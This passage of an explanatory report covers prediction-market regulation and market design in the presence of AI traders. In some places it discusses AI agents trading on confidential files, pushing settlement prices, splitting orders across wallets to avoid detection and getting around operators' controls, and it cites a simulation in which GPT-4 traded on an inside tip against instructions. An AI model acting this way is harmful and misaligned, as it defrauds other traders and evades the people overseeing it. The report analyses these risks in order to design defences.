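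A ruling on sports contracts may not decide whether a contract on a military raid is a swap. According to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026), prosecutors argue that the Maduro contracts are "inherently economic" and would be swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court. If courts accept that distinction, the federal ban on insider trading could cover bets on wars and elections but not bets on football matches.

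### New federal rules

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved its final rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Federal law lets the commission ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal acts if they are contrary to the public interest. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that the commission will first ask whether a contract's settlement depends on one of these activities, and then whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The commission had proposed banning all such contracts in 2024 but withdrew the plan in February 2026. The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

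A contract that pays out when a leader loses power can also pay someone who kills the leader. Kalshi's market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave power had $54 million in trading volume when he was killed. The exchange paid only partial refunds, citing the federal ban on profiting from assassination, and many traders were furious.

A proposal from December 3 would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and trading with credit cards. A third measure, approved in November, will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). This measure matters more for catching manipulators because it will help investigators find the person behind an account, though they can't tell from a name whether that person or an AI model chose the trades.

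None of the three measures is aimed at AI traders. In August 2026, the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee discussed prediction markets and AI in derivatives markets in separate sessions.

### Europe

Which European rules apply to a contract depends on whether it is a financial instrument or a bet. EU financial law lists derivatives on the weather and official economic statistics as financial instruments, but has no similar entry for elections. A contract on the temperature in Paris may therefore be a derivative, while one on the French presidency looks more like gambling.

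Exchanges can't easily reach customers in Europe, whether their contracts count as binary options or as gambling. In 2018, the EU's securities regulator temporarily banned selling binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to retail customers. Most national regulators then adopted their own bans. Exchanges generally need a national licence to offer contracts that count as gambling. Polymarket blocked people in France from betting in late 2024, after the French gambling regulator began looking into it.

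If a contract counts as a financial instrument on a European trading venue, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies, and it is stricter than American law. It forbids trades that are likely to give a false signal or hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. Regulators don't have to prove that the trader intended to manipulate the price, although criminal prosecutors do. The regulation's ban on insider dealing is also broader than Rule 180.1's and generally doesn't require deception.

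Britain has long licensed betting exchanges, and its Gambling Act 2005 makes it a crime to cheat at gambling, including by interfering with the event people are betting on. British prosecutors therefore don't have to argue about whether a bet on an event is a swap. In April 2025, the Gambling Commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

### The exchanges' own rules

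An exchange can forbid conduct that federal law allows. In April 2026, Kalshi published disciplinary notices against three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns, which its Rule 5.17(z) forbids. Two settled and one contested, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. Rule 180.1 might not apply to a candidate who bets on winning, because the candidate may not have betrayed anyone's confidence. But a candidate can also bet on losing and then stop campaigning.

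Levin and colleagues note that some exchanges ban insider-like trading more broadly than the CFTC or the Justice Department may be able to. Exchange rules are also easier to enforce, because an exchange can discipline a member without first establishing that its contracts are swaps. But an exchange can only fine or exclude its own users, and someone excluded from one exchange may be able to trade on another.

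Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket bans automated trading, and both offer an API for placing orders. The exchanges depend on bots for many of their standing offers, so a ban would hurt their business. The rules on fraud and manipulation apply whether a person or a program runs the account.

Some exchanges also keep lists of restricted participants, such as the athletes and officials in a match. Alvarez & Marsal's *Market Conduct Surveillance in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the industry is investing in controls that include these lists and stronger identity checks. A list of people does not cover an AI agent that reads an athlete's medical file and trades from someone else's account.

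### How exchanges look for misconduct

The CFTC expects exchanges to monitor trading in real time, investigate anomalies and discipline offenders. It also warns them that contracts are at greater risk of manipulation when they depend on what one person or a small group does, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The "mention markets" that Brian Armstrong settled by reciting a list of words are an extreme example.

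Polymarket's main platform has a public ledger but anonymous traders. Its head of investigations, Shana Bautista, told Reuters that the company uses machine learning, blockchain analysis and outside firms to look for suspicious trades. The company says it has referred more than a hundred cases to law enforcement, including Van Dyke's wallet and many possible insider bets on American military action in Iran (Gillison, 2026, *Polymarket stands ready to fight misconduct as US midterms loom*). Iowa Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that it had also investigated "dozens" of election-related cases by late October.

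We can't tell from these numbers whether the surveillance works, because nobody knows how many offences there were. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective says other researchers and the press had missed many of the wallets it found. A 2022 settlement also requires the company to keep Americans off its international platform, but analysts say some still trade there.

Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, which makes small bets easier to investigate. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October the exchange was reviewing a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary. As with tampering, a winning long shot is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the bettor had inside information.

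An AI trader could make its trades harder to spot by splitting a position among many small orders or, on an anonymous exchange, many wallets. But it may leave better evidence than a person does. If its operator keeps logs, investigators can see which files the model opened before it traded and what it wrote about them. They usually have to infer this about a human trader from emails and the timing of the bets.

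### Who answers for an AI trader's acts?

An AI model isn't a legal person, so if it breaks the rules, only its operator or developer can be liable, and possibly neither is. No court appears to have decided such a case involving a prediction market, so the table applies existing American legal tests to an AI trader that uses a client's confidential files or pushes a settlement price.

| What the operator did | Likely position of the operator |
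|---|---|
| Told the AI to use the files or push the price | Liable, as if the operator had made the trades |
| Asked only for profit, then saw the pattern and let it continue | Probably liable, because the operator now knew |
| Asked only for profit and gave the AI unrestricted access to the files | Uncertain; depends on whether this was reckless |
| Blocked the files and monitored the trades, but the AI got around the controls | Probably not liable for fraud; the exchange may still act |

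The first row has a close precedent. Michael Coscia used software to place his orders and still became the first person convicted of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work as decoys, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Those instructions were evidence of Coscia's intent, which a prompt that tells a model only to make money would not provide.

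The law on price manipulation requires a specific intent to create an artificial price, which leaves a serious gap when the trader is an AI. Suppose an operator tells an AI trader only to make a profit, and it learns to buy bitcoin just before the five-minute contracts settle. The price is artificial and the AI caused it, but the operator may never have thought of the scheme. The model may even have written in its notes that it was buying to move the settlement price. A court would then have to decide whether a model can have an intention, and whether the law can attribute that intention to the operator.

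One section of the Commodity Exchange Act might help prosecutors because it treats the acts of any "official, agent, or other person" working for a company or individual, within the scope of that work, as the employer's own. An employer can therefore be liable for a human trader's manipulation without having known about it. But the words "or other person" suggest that an agent must also be a person. Even if a court accepted an AI model as an agent, the section would attribute only the model's acts to the employer, and somebody must still have had the necessary intention.

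The fraud rule is easier to apply to a careless operator because recklessness is enough. Courts set a high standard for recklessness, roughly that the danger was so obvious that the operator must have been aware of it. An accounting firm that gave a profit-seeking trading agent access to its clients' unpublished results might well be reckless by that standard. The firm could hardly call the risk unforeseeable, because in the best-known simulation of this kind, GPT-4 usually traded on an inside tip even though it had been told that management disapproved.

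Prosecutors would also have to prove a duty to keep the files confidential. That may be the easier part to prove. *CFTC Misappropriation Enforcement, Confidentiality Governance, and Compliance Controls for Prediction Markets*, an article in the Futures and Derivatives Law Report, says the CFTC has established such a duty from a company's routine governance records. The article advises firms to identify which parts of the business hold information that could decide a contract. A firm that uses AI agents would also need to know which agents hold such information.

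An agent told only not to disclose a file could trade on it and still obey the instruction, which is close to the defence that the judge in Van Dyke's case has barred. To prevent this, an operator has to forbid the agent to use the information or deny it access to the file.

The company that built the model is usually harder to hold responsible, because it sells a general tool and may not know that anyone is trading with it. Even a maker of specialised trading software can escape liability. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote a program for a trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

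Requiring intent also weakens deterrence. In an earlier example, tampering cost a trader $50 and added $15,000 to the value of the trader's contracts, but a 40% risk of a $40,000 penalty made it unprofitable. If an AI trader does the tampering and prosecutors can prove the operator's intent in only a quarter of detected cases, the expected penalty falls from $16,000 to $4,000, and the operator gains $10,950 on average. Operators are also harder to convict if they never read the AI's notes. Courts limit this advantage by treating deliberate ignorance much like knowledge, but only if the operator already suspected what the notes would show.

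## Which market designs make honesty pay?

Prosecutors can punish market manipulation only if they find the culprit and prove intent, which is hard when an AI model chose the trades. Market designers can instead try to make dishonest trading unprofitable, whether the trader is a person or an AI. Most known designs address only one kind of dishonesty, and some make another kind more tempting.

### Paying for deeper markets

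A false price can last in a thin market because nobody earns enough by correcting it. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a sponsor can raise that reward by choosing a larger liquidity parameter, b. If the true probability is 50%, moving the price from 55 cents to 50 cents earns an average of 50 cents when b is 100 and $50 when b is 10,000.

The sponsor's largest possible loss grows at the same rate. In a yes-or-no market that starts at 0.50, that loss is b ln 2, or $69 when b is 100 and $6,931 when b is 10,000. The sponsor therefore risks about $138 for each dollar of reward for correcting that 5-point error.

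The sponsor can pay less by closing the market early. If traders leave the price at 80 cents and 80% is the right probability, the sponsor pays $19 on average. If trading continues until everyone knows the result, somebody will move the price to 0 or 100 cents and collect the other $50 for trading on public news.

A large b also has drawbacks. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes $5,108 when b is 10,000, so if the traders have little money, the price stays near its starting point whatever they know. A larger subsidy also increases the reward for tampering with the outcome. A trader who can make a 5% event certain earns at most $300 when b is 100 but about $30,000 when b is 10,000, so subsidies are best suited to questions whose outcomes traders can't influence.

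The incentive to correct a subsidised price has been proved mathematically only for traders who meet the conditions of the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The field evidence is indirect, because it comes from an experiment that randomised price manipulations rather than subsidies. In that experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that the effects of their manipulations on Manifold faded faster in markets with recent trading.

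### Interest on money tied up in a bet

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. The contract is worth buying if it settles tomorrow. But if it settles in five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would grow to 61 cents, more than the 60 cents the trader expects from the contract, so the trader does better to buy the bond and leave the price uncorrected. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, partly to solve this problem.

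Few long-term contracts have opened and settled since then, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the policy on AI traders. Each of the 400 simulated markets had ten GPT-5.2 traders with $10,000 each. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. After ten rounds of trading through an order book, the traders could put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%.

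Maresca varied whether the event would settle in four days or two years, and whether positions earned the safe rate of interest.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best buying and selling offers | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
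| Trading volume | $135,239 | $120,057 | $157,395 |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the price error without interest and 0.12 points with it. Even the larger figure is small compared with the 6 points Maresca's theoretical model predicted. The clearer benefit of interest was that traders committed far more money. Maresca suggests this could make long-term markets harder to manipulate, which is plausible, but none of the simulated traders were told to manipulate the market.

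The participation figures probably make the policy look better than it is. Maresca left out cautious traders after pilot runs in which they put most or all of their money into the outside assets. The traders also received all their information at the start, whereas in a real two-year market much of it would arrive later.

An exchange can pay interest on positions without much expense. It holds a dollar for every pair of Yes and No contracts, and the pair's market value is about a dollar, so it can fund the interest by investing that money safely. At 4%, interest on the $1.2 billion of open positions that Kalshi and Polymarket held in July 2026 would come to $48 million a year. But the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price, so if a manipulator moves the price against an honest trader, that trader earns less interest while the false price lasts.

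### Paying less for late information

Neither subsidies nor interest stops a trader from withholding information until others have traded. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) proposes discounting the score for a trade more the later it comes. In the earlier example with two coins, Ana expected to make $14.38 by trading at once and $34.66 by waiting for Ben. She would do better to trade at once if the discount made a trade after Ben's earn less than 41% of what the same trade would earn before his.

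That is a steep discount, and a designer would have to know roughly how much traders can gain by waiting. Reducing every score by 59% is also equivalent to reducing b by 59%, so the market becomes less liquid and its price easier to move as it nears its close. Discounting makes sense when traders start with most of the relevant information. It would work badly for an election, where much important news comes late.

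The same paper considers paying every trader the score of the final forecast. Everyone then wants that forecast to be accurate, so traders gain nothing by misleading each other, though they also have no reason to hurry.

### Making the outcome harder to change

The best field evidence for any of these remedies is Polymarket's switch to an averaged bitcoin price in August 2026, after which the suspicious trading on Binance largely stopped. If a trader pushes a price by x for s seconds, the average over T seconds moves by only xs/T. The trader must push the price much further, or hold it up for the whole period while other people sell to it. Lengthening the contract is another option, since Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts showed little sign of manipulation even under the old rule.

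Weather contracts could use the same methods. A four-degree spike that lasts twelve minutes raises an hourly average by only 0.8 degrees. Someone who warms one of five thermometers by four degrees raises the mean by 0.8 degrees, but the median stays within the range of the other four readings. They would have to tamper with three thermometers to control the median.

Even when a contract settles on an average, a small manipulation can still decide the bet if the true average is just below the threshold. Averaging also changes what people are betting on, so an orchard owner worried about frost in one valley gets less protection from a contract on the average of five valleys.

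### Limiting how much anyone can win

An exchange can make tampering unprofitable by keeping the number of contracts one trader may hold below

(c + dF) / (p1 − p0),

which is the cost of interfering plus the expected penalty, divided by the rise in the event's probability.

In the earlier example, the equipment cost $50, the penalty was $40,000 and the probability rose by 75 points. A limit of about 10,700 contracts is low enough if the chance of getting caught is 20%, but the limit has to be 600 if the chance is 1%. An exchange rarely knows this chance, so it can't be sure that its limit is low enough.

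A low limit also keeps honest information out of the price. Under the LMSR with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, a trader who believes 70% but can stake only $20 can raise the price only to about 0.59. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, describe a version of market scoring rules by Huang and Shoham that limits trades to contain manipulators who don't care about losing money, and note that such limits may interfere with learning what traders really believe. Studies of the 2024 election disagree about whether PredictIt's $850 cap helped or hurt accuracy.

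A limit must also apply to the person or company behind an account. One operator with 100 anonymous wallets turns a $20 limit into a $2,000 limit, and AI agents make it easy to run 100 wallets that appear to trade independently.

### Refusing bets that one person can decide

An exchange can also decline to list a contract. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) compare this with life insurance. The law refuses to recognise a policy on a stranger's life because the buyer could only gain from the death, whereas someone who insures a spouse would suffer from it. This avoids relying on prosecution after a murder. Macey and Enriques would refuse contracts on whether a referee calls a foul, an executive says a particular word or a candidate withdraws.

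They would leave lawful trading on private information alone because it makes the price more accurate. They cite a study that flagged 967 of about 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, responsible for around 0.2% of the trading volume. They also worry little about traders who only try to push prices, because they think such attempts are usually self-defeating. That fits busy election markets, but Rasooly and Rozzi found that the effects of small pushes could last for two months in thin markets.

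American exchanges must already list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", as Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* explains. The federal proposal of June 2026 took a similar approach to sport, favouring contracts on final scores and season-long statistics over those on one person's actions, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026).

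*Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the danger of sabotage is smaller than it seems. It argues that people seldom sabotage companies to profit from the fall in their shares, although the stock market offers far more money than a typical prediction market. Its first remedy is to ensure that courts can obtain trading records. But it allows for an exception when someone can trade with their own money, cause the harm personally and feel safe from detection. The Paris thermometer case fits this exception fairly well, and an AI agent that controls a social media account could also act without an accomplice.

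Refusing contracts on events that one person can decide would prevent some useful forecasts. A bank, for example, may want to know whether a finance minister will resign. A strict rule would also end companies' internal markets on their own product launches. It is also hard to decide which contracts to refuse, since a goalkeeper can't decide a match alone but can make defeat much more likely.

### Scoring rules that don't reward harm

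A sponsor that can't refuse the question may be able to change how it pays forecasters. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies "principal-aligned" scoring rules, under which a forecaster still does best by reporting honestly but can't gain by making the outcome worse for the sponsor (the "principal").

Suppose a company pays an employee to forecast the probability that a product will launch on time, and the payment is $100 × (1 − squared error). An employee who says 20% gets $36 if the launch is on time and $96 if it is late, so sabotage is worth up to $60. Adding a $100 bonus for an on-time launch raises the $36 to $136, so the employee no longer has a reason to cause a delay. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so reporting honestly is still best. $100 is the smallest bonus that removes the incentive to sabotage for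 every possible forecast, because an employee who says 0% gets nothing from the original rule if the launch is on time and $100 if it is late.

Removing the motive for sabotage becomes expensive when there are many traders. If they share a market that uses the same quadratic rule and starts at 50%, the sponsor loses at most $25 however many traders take part, because each trader pays what the previous one is owed. But a trader who pushes the forecast from 50% to zero gains $25 if the launch fails and loses $75 if it succeeds. Offsetting that difference takes a $100 bonus for a successful launch, and the sponsor has to offer it to everyone who might take that position. If ten traders each find the forecast at 50%, the bonuses come to $1,000.

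Shi and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. With n forecasters, any mechanism that avoids rewarding harm costs the sponsor, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one without that restriction. A similar result holds when the sponsor's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions. On an open exchange, a bonus for taking part would also attract people with no information, and one operator could register a thousand AI agents to collect it.

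A company might do better to change its employees' pay. Di and colleagues analysed two employees who work on a project while trading on whether it will succeed. If hard work earns a reward separate from trading, and that reward falls within a suitable range, both employees work hard, as they would without the market, and trade honestly. If hard work is no burden and brings no such reward, the market may give them an incentive to slack off and misreport. The result covers only two employees and up to four rounds, and it assumes each employee believes the other is thinking only about the current trade.

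### When nobody can check the answer

Some questions never get a clear answer, such as whether a health programme caused a fall in deaths. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters on such questions. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees the earlier forecasts. After each report, there is a small probability α that the market ends. When it does, the final forecast is used in place of the true answer, and the last k forecasters receive a flat fee.

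Suppose a forecaster moved the forecast from q0 to q, and the final forecast is r. The payment, scaled by b as in the LMSR, is

b [ r ln(q/q0) + (1−r) ln((1−q)/(1−q0)) ].

This is the LMSR's formula for expected profit, with the final forecast in place of the forecaster's own belief. With b = 100, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% receives $16.70 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 24 cents if it is 60%.

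The final forecaster's report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because they have seen everyone else's reports. But an early forecaster might try to mislead the later ones, since agreement on a confident answer pays better than agreement on an uncertain one. The k forecasters in between are meant to prevent this, because the more independent information they bring, the less any single report can influence the end result.

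Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough. If every forecaster receives a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, then with 45 later forecasters, each person expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their own belief, whatever they report. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. In a market that requires 45 later forecasters and has 65 forecasters on average, each participant has about a 50% chance of receiving only the flat fee.

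Honest reporting is an equilibrium under five assumptions, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. First, everyone must be risk-neutral and fully rational, and know that the others are too. Second, they must share the same starting beliefs. Third, different clues must lead to different beliefs, so that others can work out the clue from the forecast. Fourth, the clues must be independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Fifth, every clue must carry a minimum amount of information, and none can be close to conclusive.

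AI traders are likely to violate the independence assumption. If fifty copies of one model make the same mistake, the final forecast will contain it too, and the market will pay them for agreeing. A single operator who controlled all the accounts could do worse by using the first to move the forecast from 50% to 99% and the rest to repeat 99%. With b = 100, the first account collects $63.71 whatever the truth is, provided the market runs long enough that this account isn't paid the flat fee instead. There is also an equilibrium in which everybody repeats the starting forecast, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible because it pays only the flat fees.

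They call for tests with real forecasters, which they had not run. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers settled it on its final prices because the replications took too long, and those prices had correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders believed they were in an ordinary market, so their accuracy doesn't show how people behave when they know that the market will settle on its own prices.

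### Knowing which model is trading

Exchanges could require each account to disclose who operates it and which AI model it uses. They could then apply position limits to each operator instead of each wallet, and investigators would know whom to ask for the model's logs. Disclosure would also help people judge how many separate opinions a price reflects.

Publishing which model each account uses would be risky, because a manipulator who knows which model holds the other side of a bet can first test false news on a copy of it. It would be safer for operators to tell the exchange privately which model they use, and for the exchange to publish only totals, such as the share of money traded using each family of models. Operators could still lie, especially where wallets are anonymous. No exchange appears to have tested such a rule.

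An exchange that knows which models are trading could also measure how often they make the same mistakes. It would give every model the same questions, hide the market prices, and wait for the events to settle. It should compute the correlation between forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, so that the shared outcome doesn't inflate it as it did in Spiro's study. The exchange could publish beside the price how many independent forecasters the models are equivalent to, or limit the combined position of models that nearly always agree.

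Such a test would be easy to cheat if it measured only correlation. An operator could add random noise to a model's answers, which lowered both correlation and accuracy in experiments by Begin and colleagues. The test would therefore have to score accuracy too, and use new questions often enough that developers couldn't train for it.

More simply, the operator can have the model supply only the forecast and let fixed code choose the trades, as in Raven-Agent. The model then can't place a manipulative trade itself, but it could still give the code a false forecast.

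### Training for honesty through a market-like game

All these remedies change what a trader can gain, but a developer could also try to change the model. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a training game with two models and a human judge. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the judge will eventually think about a question. The other, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the judge's opinion as far as possible from that forecast. The two take turns until the forecast stops changing. After training, the developer keeps only the predictor.

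Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the predictor forecasts that the judge will end up 80% confident that it is. The adversary points out an error in the load calculation, and the judge's confidence drops to 30%. Training then makes the predictor more likely to anticipate that argument. If the adversary finds a good reply to its own criticism, the predictor must learn to anticipate the reply as well. In the ideal case, the predictor's forecast matches the opinion the judge would hold after hearing every relevant argument.

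Hubinger got the idea from outcome manipulation, in which a trader profits more the further it can move an event's probability away from the market price. If the price stays stable with such a trader in the market, it must already reflect anything the trader could do. In the training game, the event is the judge's opinion, and arguments are the only permitted way to change it.

The adversary must optimize only for its current argument. If it planned ahead, it could release its information gradually and collect a reward for each change of opinion, much as Ana gained by waiting. Hubinger would discourage lies by letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and expose their false claims. He would also have the predictor help the judge check whether either model has started to plan ahead.

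The most serious objection is that the game rewards the predictor for forecasting a person's opinion, which can differ from the truth. If a false argument persuades people more than any rebuttal does, the predictor will probably learn to give the false answer. Hubinger acknowledges this problem and hopes that cross-examination will reduce it. Debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, has the same problem.

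Another objection, from a comment on the post, is that the judge has to do too much work. Suppose the task is to sum 1,024 numbers and each argument can cover only one addition. In a debate, one side states a total for each half of the list, and the other picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after about ten steps the judge has only one addition to check. In Hubinger's game, the judge needs around a thousand additions to reach the answer. Letting the judge rely on the predictor's own answers for shorter lists would help, but many questions don't divide so neatly into smaller ones. For those questions, two wrong answers could each appear to confirm the other.

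Nobody appears to have tested whether this training makes a model more honest. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small version with existing open models in the roles but did not train them. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes a related system in which models trade towards a shared probability as they add evidence. It too relies on traders that don't plan ahead, which is hard to verify in a capable model.

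### The remedies compared

The table includes competitive scoring and partly random choices, which are two remedies for forecasts that influence decisions. Hudson shows that a decision maker who combines the two can leave catastrophic actions out of the random draw. Each proof depends on its own assumptions about the traders.

| Remedy | Condition it restores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised liquidity | Correcting a false price is worth the effort | Proved for the LMSR; only indirect field evidence |
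| Interest on positions | A correct long-term bet is worth holding | Simulated with AI traders; exchanges already use it |
| Discounts for late trades | Revealing information early pays best | Proved |
| Averaged settlement | Changing the outcome costs more than it earns | Seen in the field for five-minute bitcoin contracts |
| Several instruments | Tampering with one reading isn't enough | Follows from arithmetic; no field test found |
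| Position limits | The gain from tampering stays below its cost | Derived in models; mixed field evidence on accuracy |
| Refusing some contracts | No trader can decide the event alone | Legal argument; effect not measured |
| Principal-aligned scoring | Harming the sponsor earns nothing | Proved, along with its high cost |
| Self-resolving markets | Honest reports pay when nobody can check the answer | Proved under five assumptions; no test found |
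| Competitive scoring and random choices | Steering a decision earns nothing | Proved; competitive scoring also tested on small neural networks |
| Disclosure of model and operator | Limits and penalties reach whoever is responsible | No test found |
| Error-correlation tests | Readers can tell how many independent opinions a price reflects | Shared errors measured in the laboratory; no test on an exchange |
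| Hubinger's training game | Misleading arguments stop paying | Informal argument; a demonstration without the training |
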